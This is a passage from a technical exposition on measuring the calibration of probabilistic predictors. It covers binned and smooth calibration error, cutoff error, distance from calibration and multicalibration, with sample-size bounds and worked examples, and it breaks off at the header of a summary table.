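The same difficulty affects methods that produce predictors. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a training procedure guarantees low ECE for every distribution, then with high probability most of its predictions fall on at most n² distinct values. The bound on that probability is informative only for strict guarantees, and at ε = δ = 0.05 it is negative. A related theorem by Angelopoulos and colleagues does apply at these values, but to procedures that adjust the outputs of an existing continuous predictor. If such a procedure guarantees an ECE of at most 0.05 with 95 percent confidence under every distribution, and the average variance of the outcome given the input exceeds 0.05, then the procedure must merge some distinct outputs at least 95 percent of the time.

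ECE has another defect, even with unlimited data, which is that a tiny change to the predictor can make a large ECE disappear. Suppose that half of all days are wet and a forecaster announces 50 percent every day. The ECE is zero. If the forecaster instead announces 50.1 percent before wet days and 49.9 percent before dry ones, it rains on all of the 50.1 percent days and on none of the others, so the ECE is 0.499. Gopalan and Hu use this two-point example to show how sharply ECE can jump. The jump does not make estimation hard here, since a modest sample is enough to estimate the frequency of rain for each of the two forecasts.

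### Binned calibration error

The usual remedy is to treat nearby predictions as equal. An evaluator divides [0, 1] into B intervals, or bins, I₁, …, I_B, and computes

> binned ECE(f) = |E[(y − f(x))·1{f(x) in I₁}]| + … + |E[(y − f(x))·1{f(x) in I_B}]|,

where the indicator 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each term is the share of cases in the bin times the gap between the bin's outcome frequency and its average prediction. The sample version replaces each expectation by an average over the n cases.

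This is a weighted calibration error whose weights are constant on each bin. The best such weight is +1 or −1 on every bin, so only 2ᴮ weights matter, and the union bound covers them. For one of them, the scores w(f(x))·(y − f(x)) lie between −1 and 1, an interval of length 2, and Hoeffding's inequality gives exp(−nε²/2) as the chance that the sample average exceeds the true one by more than ε. The opposite error needs no separate count, because flipping all the signs of w turns a shortfall into an excess. The chance that any weight misses the tolerance is therefore at most 2ᴮ·exp(−nε²/2), and solving for n gives

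> n ≥ 2(B·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

With 15 bins and ε = δ = 0.05, this bound gives 10,715 samples, compared with 738 for the accuracy of the same predictor. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) has a bound of the same form but with ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), which would give 11,269.

The evaluator has to fix the bins before seeing the sample. If a predictor outputs only a few distinct values, each value can be its own bin, and binned ECE then equals ECE. A forecaster who always rounds to a multiple of 10% has 11 possible forecasts, and 8,497 samples are enough for a guarantee on the true ECE. Rounding a continuous predictor produces a different predictor, whose ECE may be much lower than the original's.

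Guaranteeing only an upper bound on the true binned ECE takes fewer samples. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the sample binned ECE is, on average, at least the true binned ECE, and that changing one case moves the sample value by at most 2/n. McDiarmid's inequality then implies that, with probability at least 1−δ, the true value is at most the sample value plus √(2·ln(1/δ)/n). Reducing this added margin to the running tolerance takes 2,397 samples, regardless of the number of bins. But the sample value can itself exceed the true one by √(B/n) on average, so with many bins the bound is valid but loose.

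### The upward bias

The number of bins matters in that second direction because the absolute values turn noise into apparent miscalibration. Take the calibrated predictor with evenly spread outputs again, and bins that each hold n/B cases. In a bin with predictions near p, the observed frequency differs from the average prediction by a random amount with standard deviation √(p(1−p)·B/n). Positive and negative errors would cancel on average, but their absolute values do not. The average absolute value of a normal variable is about 0.80 standard deviations, and the average of √(p(1−p)) over all p is π/8, or 0.39. So the predictor's measured binned ECE averages about

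> 0.31·√(B/n).

With 1,000 cases, the estimate is 0.04 for 15 bins and about 0.10 for 100 bins, although the true value is zero in both cases. If the bins are so narrow that each contains at most one case, the estimate becomes the average of |y − f(x)|, which is again 1/3.

By a normal approximation, this predictor needs about 1,050 samples before its measured binned ECE with 15 bins stays below 0.05 with 95 percent probability. The smallest sample size that works for every distribution therefore lies between roughly 1,050 and 10,715. For large B, both bounds grow in proportion to B/ε², so they differ only by a constant factor.

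Chatterjee and Barber calculate the bias for squared errors. With B equal bins, this same predictor has an average squared binned ECE of almost exactly B/(6n) when n is much larger than B. The factor 1/6 is the average of p(1−p).

Biases of this size matter because many real predictors have small calibration errors. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) took 176 yes/no classifiers with test sets of 915 to 10,177 cases. They fitted a curve of outcome frequencies to each classifier's real outcomes, then drew new outcomes from that curve so they knew the true calibration error exactly. The median true ECE was 0.012, about a third of the binned ECE that a perfectly calibrated predictor gets with 15 bins on 1,000 cases. Most estimators that fit the frequencies and measure the gaps on the same cases, as binned ECE does, overestimated the true error in 69 to 98 percent of trials.

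### What bins hide, and how many to use

Binning also causes an error in the opposite direction. If the forecast is too high in one part of a bin and too low in another, the two gaps cancel, so binned ECE is never larger than ECE and can be far smaller. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example with x spread evenly over [0, 1]. The outcome is 1 if x lies in the middle half and 0 otherwise, and the predictor is f(x) = 1/2 + η(x − 1/2) for a tiny η. Since f gives each x a different value, its ECE is 1/2. With two bins divided at 1/2, half the outcomes in each bin are 1, and binned ECE is only η/4.

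In the two-point example, where the forecasts are 49.9 and 50.1 percent, the score depends on whether the number of equal-width bins is odd or even. Fifteen bins put both forecasts into the middle bin, and the score is 0. Ten bins have a boundary at 0.5 that separates the forecasts, and the score is 0.499.

Binning can hide miscalibration, and better data does not reveal it. Chatterjee and Barber construct a predictor whose true frequencies alternate between a fixed amount above the forecast and the same amount below it. If the amount is 20 percentage points and the pattern repeats 1,000 times across the range of forecasts, the squared ECE is 0.04, but the squared binned ECE with ten bins is at most 0.0004.

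To draw conclusions about ECE itself, an evaluator therefore has to assume that the gap r(p) does not oscillate too fast. If r(p) changes at most L times as fast as p, the error from cancellation is at most L/B with B equal-width bins, while the sampling error is of order √(B/n). More bins reduce the first error and increase the second. The two balance when B is of order n^(1/3), which leaves a total error of order n^(−1/3). *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives an optimal number of bins by minimizing a bound on the total bias, and Hanada and Futami obtain the same n^(1/3) rule for labels that may contain errors.

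The assumption makes the sample size finite but still large. For L = 1 and error-free labels, Hanada and Futami's bound requires about 81,000 samples and 63 bins for a tolerance of 0.05 at 95 percent confidence. Halving the tolerance to 0.025 requires about 625,000 samples, nearly eight times as many, whereas halving the tolerance for accuracy requires four times as many. The evaluator also has to assume a value for L, because data cannot confirm it for the same reason that they cannot bound ECE without the assumption.

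Detecting miscalibration takes fewer samples than estimating calibration error. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, studies predictors that output a whole probability distribution for a numerical outcome. Calibration error is defined differently in that setting, but binning involves the same trade-off. With B bins, detection takes a sample of order √B, compared with order B for estimation. With 5,000 samples and a calibration error of 0.127, a test can use up to 303 bins while keeping the probabilities of a false alarm and of missed miscalibration at a total of 10 percent.

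Evaluators choose the number of bins by convention or rule of thumb, and the choice affects the published figures. For example, *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The prediction is the model's stated confidence, and the outcome is whether its answer is correct. The ECE differs by up to about 13 percent between 10 and 20 bins. Most of the stated confidences are a few round numbers such as 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin boundary moves many answers into a different bin. Giving each round number its own bin would remove this source of variation.

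Chatterjee and Barber compared several rules for choosing the number of bins on four pretrained models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Ten bins worked well for two of the models but not consistently for the others, and one bin per 20 cases gave a persistent upward bias. The ECESweep rule, which Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds bins as long as the observed frequency never falls from one bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for language models. The rule depends on higher predictions going with higher frequencies, so it may miss an oscillating gap.

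### Correcting the bias

Noise inflates the squared gap in a bin by a known amount, the variance of the bin's outcome frequency. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), Ananya Kumar, Percy Liang and Tengyu Ma study an estimator, already used by meteorologists, that subtracts this amount. For a bin with m cases, of which a fraction q are positive, it subtracts q(1−q)/(m−1) from the squared gap before averaging over bins.

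Random error remains after the subtraction, but it grows more slowly with the number of bins than the bias does. For a calibrated predictor with evenly spread outputs, the uncorrected bias is B/(6n), while the corrected estimate has a standard deviation of about √(B/15)/n. With 15 bins and 1,000 cases, the bias is 0.0025 and the standard deviation is about 0.001. With 150 bins, they are 0.025 and about 0.003. The corrected estimator therefore needs a sample of order √B instead of B to estimate the squared calibration error of a nearly calibrated predictor to a given tolerance.

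The correction applies to squared error. Taking the square root of the corrected estimate introduces a new bias, and the estimate can be negative when the true error is small. The correction also does not account for gaps that cancel inside a bin, so the impossibility theorem still applies.

Chatterjee and Barber's estimator, rankECE, does not use bins. If two cases had exactly the same prediction p, the product (y − p)(y′ − p) would average to the squared gap, with no bias from noise. rankECE therefore sorts the cases by prediction and averages this product over neighbouring pairs. Its expected value never exceeds the squared ECE and falls short by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total up-and-down movement of the gap r(p) as p goes from 0 to 1. In the example with 1,000 oscillations, V is at most 800, so 100,000 cases bring the shortfall below 0.01. With 3,735 cases, the estimate is within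 0.05 of its expected value for any distribution. But 0.05 in squared ECE corresponds to a typical gap of 22 percentage points, so this tolerance is much looser than the one for ECE.

Berta and colleagues return to the weights b. Their estimator, V-ECE, uses one part of the sample to guess whether the true frequency is above or below each prediction. It applies the guessed signs to the rest of the sample, then repeats with the parts exchanged. The bettor, in other words, learns a strategy on some days and plays it on others. A strategy fixed in advance earns at most the ECE on average, so V-ECE underestimates the ECE on average instead of overestimating it. Wrong signs add little error where the gap between the prediction and the true frequency is small, and the right sign is easy to find where the gap is large.

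Fixing one b in advance also gives a guarantee for any distribution, because the measured gain is then a simple average. With 2,397 fresh cases, the measured gain minus 0.05 is a lower bound on ECE at 95 percent confidence. An evaluator can therefore show at this confidence level that a predictor is badly calibrated, but not, in general, that it is well calibrated.

On the 176 classifiers, the V-ECE variants overestimated the true ECE in 13 to 34 percent of trials, and the default version recovered a median of 84 percent of it. The default version was statistically tied in accuracy with binned ECE using 15 equal-mass bins, and it was worse than estimators that reuse the same cases at ranking the eight models on each dataset by their ECE.

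## Calibration measures that can be estimated

ECE is hard to estimate because the bettor may use any strategy. If the bettor is limited to a suitably small set of strategies, a finite sample is enough. Gopalan and Hu list four desirable properties for a measure of miscalibration: it should be meaningful for decisions, be efficient to estimate, change little when the predictor changes slightly, and extend beyond yes/no outcomes. No known measure has all four.

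### Smooth calibration error

In 2008 Sham Kakade and Dean Foster proposed a measure that amounts to limiting the bettor to strategies that change gradually with the price. A weight function w from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] is 1-Lipschitz if |w(p) − w(q)| ≤ |p − q| for all p and q. The smooth calibration error is

> smCE(f) = max over 1-Lipschitz w of E[ w(f(x))·(y − f(x)) ].

A forecaster who announces 50.1 percent before wet days and 49.9 percent before dry ones has an ECE of 0.499. The smooth error weights each day's error by a function of the prediction with slope at most 1, so the weights on these two predictions differ by at most 0.002. If wet and dry days are equally common, the smooth error is therefore only about 0.0005. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) proves that changing the predictions by *a* on average changes the smooth error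 by at most 2*a*.

They also bound the Rademacher complexity of the 1-Lipschitz weights, which leads to a sample size of order 1/ε². A direct argument gives the same order with an explicit constant. Every such w equals its value at 0 plus its accumulated slope w′, which lies between −1 and 1. Therefore

> E[w(f(x))·(y − f(x))] = w(0)·E[y − f(x)] + ∫₀¹ w′(t)·E[(y − f(x))·1{f(x) > t}] dt.

The expectations on the right do not involve w. Each is an average of scores between −1 and 1, so its sample version misses the truth by at most 1/√n on average. The first term therefore contributes an error of at most 1/√n on average, whatever w is, and so does the integral, because it averages the errors over t instead of picking out the worst one. Replacing one case changes the largest error over all w by at most 2/n, so McDiarmid's inequality gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

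> |smCE_S(f) − smCE_D(f)| ≤ (2 + √(2·ln(1/δ)))/√n.

At ε = δ = 0.05 this comes to 7,913 samples, about eleven times the 738 for accuracy but fewer than the 10,715 for binned ECE with 15 bins, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose bins. The true minimum may be much lower, but it is at least about 384, the number of samples needed to estimate the smooth error of a predictor that always outputs 0.5. For that predictor, the smooth error is the distance between 0.5 and the frequency of positive outcomes.

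To compute the smooth error of a sample, sort the cases by prediction, v₁ ≤ … ≤ vₙ, and look for the weights x₁, …, xₙ between −1 and 1 that maximize

> (1/n)·(x₁(y₁ − v₁) + … + xₙ(yₙ − vₙ)), subject to |xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ| ≤ vᵢ₊₁ − vᵢ.

It is enough to limit the change in weight between neighbouring predictions, because these limits add up along the line, and straight segments between the points complete the weight function. The goal and constraints are linear, so this is a linear program. Suppose the predictions are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, with outcomes 1, 0 and 1. The gaps y − v are 0.7, −0.4 and 0.1. A bettor with no limit on how fast the weights change would use 1, −1 and 1 and gain 0.4 on average. The gradual bettor, holding 1 ticket at the first price, must hold at least 0.9 at the second, so the best weights are 1, 0.9 and 1, and the average gain is about 0.147. For large samples, Hu, Jambulapati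 and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time*, rewrite the program as a flow problem on a simple graph and solve it exactly in time of order n·log²n.

### Cutoff calibration error

Rossellini and colleagues start from the way people use forecasts. A doctor rarely needs to distinguish a risk of 73 percent from one of 74 percent, but has to know whether it exceeds the level that calls for treatment. Their cutoff calibration error therefore uses intervals as weights:

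> Cutoff(f) = max over intervals I of | E[(y − f(x))·1{f(x) in I}] |.

Cutoff calibration error is the largest average gain per day that a bettor can make by picking a price range and either always buying or always selling one ticket when the forecast falls inside it. The ticket is priced at the forecast and pays 1 if the event happens. Suppose a forecaster predicts 50.1 percent on the half of days when the event happens and 49.9 percent on the other days. Buying at every price above 50 percent gains 0.499 on half of the days, so the cutoff error is about 0.25. Like ECE, cutoff error can jump when the predictor barely changes.

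If the cutoff error is c and a range of forecasts contains a share s of all cases, the average forecast in that range differs from the frequency of positive outcomes there by at most c/s. For c = 0.05, the bound is 10 percentage points for a range with half of the cases and 50 points for a range with a tenth of them.

The estimator replaces the expectation with the sample average and searches over all intervals. The search needs only a running total of the gaps y − v, starting from 0, with the cases sorted by prediction and cases with tied predictions added in one step. The sum over any interval is the difference between two running totals, so the largest absolute sum is the highest total minus the lowest. In the three-case example the totals are 0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.4, so the cutoff error is 0.7/3, or about 0.233.

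Rossellini and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, this estimate misses the true cutoff error by at most

> (20 + √(2·ln(1/δ)))/√n.

The rate 1/√n is the best possible, but the constant is large. At ε = δ = 0.05, the bound requires 201,561 samples, 273 times as many as estimating accuracy requires.

For yes/no outcomes, a tighter proof removes most of that. The expectation for an interval I is the share of cases that are positive with a prediction in I, minus the average of f(x)·1{f(x) in I}. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality, with high probability all cumulative shares are within η of their true values at once. The share of cases in an interval is the difference of two cumulative shares, so it is within 2η, and the same reasoning applies to the positive cases. The average of f(x)·1{f(x) in I} equals the average, over levels s from 0 to 1, of the share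 of cases with a prediction in I and above s. Those predictions also form an interval, so this part is within 2η too, and the total error is at most 4η. Setting η = 0.0125 and giving each of the two uses of the inequality a failure probability of 0.025 yields n ≥ ln(80)/(2 × 0.0125²), or 14,023 samples.

The required number of samples cannot be much below 620. If a predictor's outputs are all distinct and very close to 0.5, and the outcomes are fair coin flips, the running total is a random walk. By a normal approximation, the difference between its highest and lowest points stays within the tolerance 95 percent of the time only with about 620 or more samples.

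The cutoff error lies between two other measures. Let dCE(f) be the distance from calibration, which is the average distance from f to the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. Then

> dCE(f)²/9 ≤ Cutoff(f) ≤ ECE(f).

The right-hand inequality holds because an interval is one of the bounded weights that define ECE. To prove the left-hand one, we cut [0, 1] into N equal intervals and replace every prediction with the frequency of positive outcomes in its interval. The new predictor is calibrated. The replacement moves predictions on average by at most 1/N, the interval width, plus the sum of the N interval gaps, each at most the cutoff error. So the distance is at most 1/N + N·Cutoff(f), and choosing N near 1/√Cutoff(f) gives the inequality. With a cutoff error of 0.01 and N = 10, the distance is at most 0.2. The smooth error is at most twice the cutoff error by the integral formula.

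The differences between these measures can all be large. The forecaster that predicts 49.9 and 50.1 percent has a distance to calibration of at most 0.001 but a cutoff error of 0.25. The oscillating predictor that binning fails to detect, with 20-point gaps and 1,000 repeats, has an ECE of 0.2 but a cutoff error of about 0.0001.

### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues proposed the distance from calibration as the standard against which to judge all other measures:

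> dCE(f) = min over perfectly calibrated g of E|f(x) − g(x)|.

A predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when it divides the inputs into groups and gives every member of a group that group's frequency of positive outcomes. Finding the distance to calibration therefore means searching over all ways of grouping the inputs.

The smooth and cutoff errors depend only on the pairs (f(x), y), but the distance also depends on the inputs x, so it cannot be estimated from pairs alone. Suppose that a forecaster announces 0 or 100 percent, each on half of the days, and that it rains half of the time whichever it announces. In one world, nothing about a day helps to predict rain, so the only calibrated predictor is the constant 50 percent, and the distance is 0.5. In another world, the input x determines whether it rains. A calibrated predictor can then keep the forecast on the half of the days when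 it was right and output 50 percent on the rest, since it rains on half of those. This predictor is 0.25 away from the forecaster, so the distance is at most 0.25. Both worlds produce the same distribution of pairs, so no estimate from pairs can be within 0.05 of the truth in both, however large the sample.

Błasiok and colleagues therefore define a lower and an upper distance, the smallest and the largest distance that a given distribution of pairs allows. The smooth error is between half the lower distance and twice the lower distance, and the upper distance is at most four times the square root of the lower one. Together these give

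> smCE(f)/2 ≤ dCE(f) ≤ 4·√(2·smCE(f)).

The square root is unavoidable. A construction with four inputs gives two cases with the same distribution of prediction-outcome pairs, but the distance from calibration is α in one and at most 4α² in the other. For α = 0.01, the distances are 0.01 and at most 0.0004.

The left side of the inequality is useful in practice, since a smooth error of 0.2 shows that the predictor is at least 0.1 away from any calibrated one. The right side is nearly useless at ordinary sample sizes. A smooth error of 0.05 gives an upper limit of 1.26, although no distance can exceed 1. Certifying a distance of at most 0.05 this way would require a smooth error below 0.00008, and by the bound above, estimating it that precisely takes about 3.2 billion samples.

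Binned ECE gives a much easier way to certify that the distance is small. Błasiok and colleagues show, by the same replacement of predictions with bin frequencies, that the distance is at most the binned ECE plus the bin width. Adding the sample binned ECE, the margin for sampling error given earlier, and the bin width therefore gives an upper limit on the distance. For a calibrated predictor with evenly spread outputs, 50,000 cases and 50 bins give about 0.01 + 0.011 + 0.02, or 0.04. An evaluator can thus certify that a predictor is close to a calibrated one, even though it is impossible to certify that its ECE is small.

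Błasiok and colleagues show that the lower distance from calibration can be estimated with an error of order 1/√n. Rossellini and colleagues cite this result for the distance from calibration itself. Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, largely settles how well that distance can be estimated, and the answer is less favourable, even when the evaluator sees the inputs as well as the pairs of predictions and outcomes.

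Qiao studies the natural estimate, the distance from calibration computed on the sample. Order 1/ε³ samples are enough to keep this estimate from exceeding the true distance by more than ε. The proof takes the nearest calibrated predictor g and merges its outputs into k values, which moves them by at most 1/k. On a sample of n cases, about n/k cases share each value, so the observed frequencies differ from the merged outputs by about √(k/n). The overestimate is at most about 1/k + √(k/n), and k = n^(1/3) balances the two terms, as in the choice of the number of bins. Tracking the constants with McDiarmid's inequality gives about 47,000 samples at ε = δ = 0.05.

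On the order of 1/ε³ samples are also necessary. Suppose k equally likely inputs have true probabilities spaced evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and f outputs exactly these probabilities. With k³ samples, each input appears about k² times, and its observed frequency is off by about 1/k. Correcting each prediction separately changes it by about 1/k. Merging neighbouring predictions changes them by a similar amount, since they are 1/(3k) apart. The sample distance is therefore of order 1/k even though the true distance is zero.

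Avoiding underestimates as well requires a sample that grows with the number N of possible inputs. Qiao proves that order √N/ε samples are necessary and order N/ε² are enough. The obstacle is the same as for ECE. For the 0-or-100-percent forecaster, the distance is about 0.25 if each of N kinds of day has its weather fixed by its own coin flip, and 0.5 if the weather is a fresh flip every day. Samples from the two cases look alike until some kind of day repeats.

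The one-sided result still gives a lower bound on the true distance. If the sample distance is 0.2, for example, the evaluator can conclude that the true distance is at least 0.15. Computing the sample distance is also difficult. Qiao proves that doing so exactly is NP-hard in general, and although an approximation algorithm exists, its running time grows steeply as the tolerance shrinks.

### Testing calibration and estimating miscalibration

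Testing only whether a predictor is calibrated is an easier problem. Hu and colleagues define a calibration test at level ε as a procedure that returns "yes" if the predictor is perfectly calibrated and "no" if its lower distance is at least ε, each with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the test on fresh data and taking the majority result brings that probability as close to 1 as desired. For predictors in between, either result is acceptable, so a "yes" rules out large miscalibration but does not establish perfect calibration.

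Comparing the sample's smooth calibration error with a threshold solves this problem with order 1/ε² samples. No test can succeed with a smaller order, because even for a predictor that always outputs 0.5, the test has to distinguish a fair coin from one with a bias of ε.

Testing whether the smooth error is zero requires a sample size of the same order as estimating it, but with a smaller constant. For example, a test can distinguish a smooth error of 0 from one of at least 0.05, with a 5 percent chance of error either way, using 13,903 samples. Estimating the smooth error to within 0.025 would also distinguish them, but the bound above requires 31,652 samples for that. If the predictor is calibrated, the scores y − f(x) have a variance of at most 1/4, which halves the constant 2 in the bound. If it is miscalibrated, the test only needs the sample average for the single best weight function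 to be large enough, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that it isn't, without any maximum over weights.

Real predictors are never perfectly calibrated, so Hu and colleagues also study a tolerant version, in which the test must answer "yes" when the lower distance is at most ε₂ and "no" when it is at least ε₁. This is close to estimating the lower distance. The smooth error solves the tolerant version only if ε₁ is at least four times ε₂, because even with unlimited data it determines the lower distance only to within a factor of two in each direction. For closer thresholds they estimate the lower distance directly, which raises the running time to order n²·log n. Tests that use any of several binned or smoothed versions of ECE in place of the lower distance need more data, with a sample size that grows at least as fast as about 1/ε^2.5.

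### What a small error means for decisions

The calibration measures that are easiest to estimate give the weakest guarantees for decisions. Rossellini and colleagues illustrate this with a population in which 75 percent of outcomes are positive. Suppose it rains on 75 percent of days and a town issues a warning whenever the forecast is at least 75 percent. A needless warning has a loss of 0.75 and a missed wet day has a loss of 0.25, which makes 75 percent the right threshold for a calibrated forecast. A forecaster announces 74.9 percent before every wet day and 75.1 percent before every dry one. These forecasts are always within 0.001 of the constant forecast of 75 percent, which is calibrated, so their distance from calibration is at most 0.001. Their smooth calibration error is also below 0.001. Yet the town warns on exactly the dry days, and its average loss is 0.375 a day. Ignoring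 the forecasts and always warning would halve this loss, and reversing the rule would eliminate it.

ECE bounds such losses. Rossellini and colleagues show that the loss from acting on the forecast exceeds the loss of the best rule based on the same forecast by at most the ECE, which is 0.376 here. If the comparison is limited to monotone rules, which warn only above some level or only below it, the excess loss is at most twice the cutoff error.

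To see why, compare the town's threshold τ with a lower one, s. The two rules differ only on days with a forecast between s and τ, and on each such day the excess cost of not warning is y − τ. This is less than y − f(x), whose sum over the interval is at most the cutoff error. A rule that warns below some level can differ from the town's on two intervals, one on each side of τ, so the bound has a factor of two. The example nearly attains the bound, with a cutoff error of 0.188 and an excess cost of 0.375.

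The restriction to monotone rules can matter, although it seems mild (Rossellini and colleagues remark that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast is between 20 and 50 percent). A predictor whose frequencies swing above and below its forecasts can have a tiny cutoff error even when a non-monotone rule would greatly reduce the loss. Estimation error also weakens the guarantee. If the measured cutoff error is zero with a tolerance of 0.05, the excess loss may still be as high as 0.1.

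Their simulation compares the measures on models that are wrong to varying degrees. In each of 100 runs, they drew x uniformly from [0, 1] and set the true probability to α(1 − 2x)² + (1 − α)x, with a random α between 0 and 1. They then fitted a logistic regression to 500 cases and used a threshold of 0.35. The fitted curve can only rise or fall, so it fits worse as α grows and the true curve becomes more U-shaped. Runs with a small ECE or cutoff error had a small excess loss. The relation between distance from calibration and excess loss was noisy and at times negligible. The simulation covers one family of curves and one threshold, so it illustrates the theorems but does not measure how often the problem occurs in practice.

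Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, work out in general which guarantees for decisions a finite sample can verify. They consider all bounded proper losses, which are losses that a forecaster minimizes on average by reporting the true probability. For a set K of functions that modify a forecast, they define the calibration decision loss as the most that any κ in K could save under any such loss:

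> CDL_K(f) = max over ℓ and κ of E[ ℓ(f(x), y) − ℓ(κ(f(x)), y) ].

The sample size needed to estimate it depends on the VC dimension of the yes/no functions "κ(p) ≥ 1/2" for κ in K. If K consists of all functions, this dimension is infinite, and no sample is large enough. If K consists of the increasing functions, the yes/no functions are thresholds, with VC dimension 1, and estimation is possible. Estimation is also possible if the functions in K may rise and fall, as long as the inputs where each function exceeds any given level form at most r intervals. The VC dimension is then 2r.

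The 1-Lipschitz functions behave differently, even though they give the smooth error when used as weights. A 1-Lipschitz κ can cross 1/2 any number of times by staying close to it, so the yes/no functions can label any finite set of points in every way, and their VC dimension is infinite. A small change in a weight changes the bettor's gain only slightly, but a small change in κ across the threshold reverses the decision. Gopalan and colleagues also show that, up to a quadratic factor, the decision loss for K matches a weighted calibration error whose weights are these yes/no functions together with the intervals from 0 to a.

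Adding noise to the forecasts gives the smooth error some value for decisions. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, add a random number between −σ and σ to each prediction before anyone acts on it. They prove that no rule based on the noisy prediction can then beat trusting it by more than order

> σ + smCE(f)/σ

under any bounded proper loss. The noise blurs a hard threshold into a response that changes at a rate of at most order 1/σ. Multiplied by σ, such a response is a 1-Lipschitz weight up to a constant, and the smooth error limits its gain. The best choice of σ is the square root of the smooth error, so a smooth error of 0.01 calls for noise of up to 10 percentage points.

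The guarantee covers only rules that use the noisy forecast. Suppose a forecaster announces a 50.1 percent chance of rain before dry days and 49.9 percent before wet ones, and the town expects rain whenever the forecast is at least 50 percent. Without noise, the town is wrong every day. With σ = 0.1, it is wrong on about half of the days, and no rule based on the noisy forecasts can do much better, although the town would be right every day if it expected rain only when the original forecast was below 50 percent.

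## Calibration over a whole class of predictors

Most of the calibration sample sizes so far hold for one predictor that the evaluator fixes before drawing the sample. Extending them to a whole class is harder than for accuracy, where each predictor's score is an average over the same population. Calibration compares forecasts with outcomes among the cases that receive a given forecast, and different predictors may group the cases differently. A thousand predictors that each use ten forecast values create up to 10,000 subsets of cases, each with its own distribution, and an infinite class can create infinitely many.

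### Groups and categories

Multicalibration, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum introduced in 2018, also requires calibration on every group in a given collection, such as the patients of each hospital or everyone over 65. The groups may overlap. Suppose half of all patients are men, of whom 20 percent fall ill, and half are women, of whom 40 percent do. A model that gives everyone a risk of 30 percent is perfectly calibrated overall but off by ten percentage points for each sex.

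Shabat and colleagues call a pair of a group U and an interval of forecasts I a category. The calibration error of a predictor f on that category is

> c(f, U, I) = E[ y − f(x) | x in U and f(x) in I ].

A category is "interesting" for f if the group makes up at least a share γ of the population and at least a share ψ of the group's members receive a forecast in I. Which categories are interesting therefore depends on the predictor. The guarantee requires that, with probability at least 1−δ, the sample value of c is within ε of the true value for every predictor in the class and every category interesting for it. When this holds, a predictor whose measured errors are all at most α has true errors of at most α + ε on these categories.

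The minimum shares keep the required sample size finite. Rare categories are a problem for training methods too. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) point out in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* that the standard algorithms correct each interval of forecasts separately, so their corrections do not carry over to new data if an interval holds too few cases. The sample size needed to find a multicalibrated predictor grows faster than the sample size needed to estimate these errors, on the order of 1/ε³ according to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*.

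### Finite classes

M predictors, G groups and forecast intervals of width λ give at most MG/λ combinations of a predictor and a category. Each interesting category contains at least a share γψ of the population, so a sample of n cases contains at least nγψ of its members on average. By a Chernoff bound, a count with average μ falls to μ/2 or below with probability at most exp(−μ/8). A union bound over all the combinations then shows that, for large enough n, every interesting category has enough cases with high probability.

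Once the number of cases in a category is fixed, those cases are independent draws from the category's own distribution. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies inside the category. Shabat and colleagues use it twice, to bring the average outcome and the average forecast each within ε/2 of the truth. This takes (2/ε²)·ln(8MG/(δλ)) cases per category, and their stated sample size is

> n ≥ (8/(ε²γψ))·ln(8MG/(δλ)).

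As with accuracy, the required sample size grows only logarithmically with the numbers of predictors and groups, whereas halving either minimum share doubles the sample size. The 2018 algorithm's bound, in the same terms, grows as 1/(ε³·γ^1.5·ψ^1.5).

In the running example, with 1,000 predictors, the whole population as the only group, intervals of width 0.1, ψ = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 457,000 samples, compared with about 236,000 for one predictor. If the evaluator instead wants the guarantee for each of ten equally large hospitals, γ falls to 0.1 and the number for 1,000 predictors rises to about 5.3 million.

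Much of this is slack in the proof. An interval with a tenth of all forecasts would receive about 45,700 of the 457,000 cases, although the Hoeffding step uses only 11,400. A tighter version treats y − f(x) as a single score, which varies over a range of at most 1.1 within an interval of width 0.1. With k cases in the category, the estimate misses by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2kε²/1.21). Averaging this bound over the random number k, instead of demanding a minimum count, gives at most

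> 2·exp(−nγψ·(1 − exp(−2ε²/1.21))).

The union bound over 1,000 predictors with ten intervals each then gives 31,281 samples.

Estimating the overall binned ECE takes fewer. With 15 bins, the earlier bound for one predictor extends to M predictors if we replace δ by δ/M, so

> n ≥ 2(15·ln 2 + ln(M/δ))/ε²,

which is 16,241 for M = 1,000. Binned ECE weights each bin by its share of the cases. An error of five percentage points in a bin with a tenth of the cases changes the total by only 0.005. Conversely, when the total tolerance is 0.05, the measured gap in such a bin can be wrong by as much as 50 points. Anyone who acts on the forecasts in one bin, for example by treating all patients with a risk between 70 and 80 percent, needs the guarantee for that bin. Its cost grows as the bins get rarer. Lowering ψ to 0.01 raises 31,281 to about 313,000, while the figure for binned ECE stays the same.

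The guarantee for categories also leaves out every bin below the minimum share. If nine of the ten bins hold 9 percent of the forecasts each and the last holds 19 percent, only the last bin is interesting at ψ = 0.1, and the guarantee doesn't cover the other 81 percent of cases.

Replacing δ by δ/1,000 extends the other one-predictor bounds in the same way. At ε = δ = 0.05, the sufficient sample sizes are:

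| Quantity to estimate within 0.05 | One predictor | 1,000 predictors |
|---|---|---|
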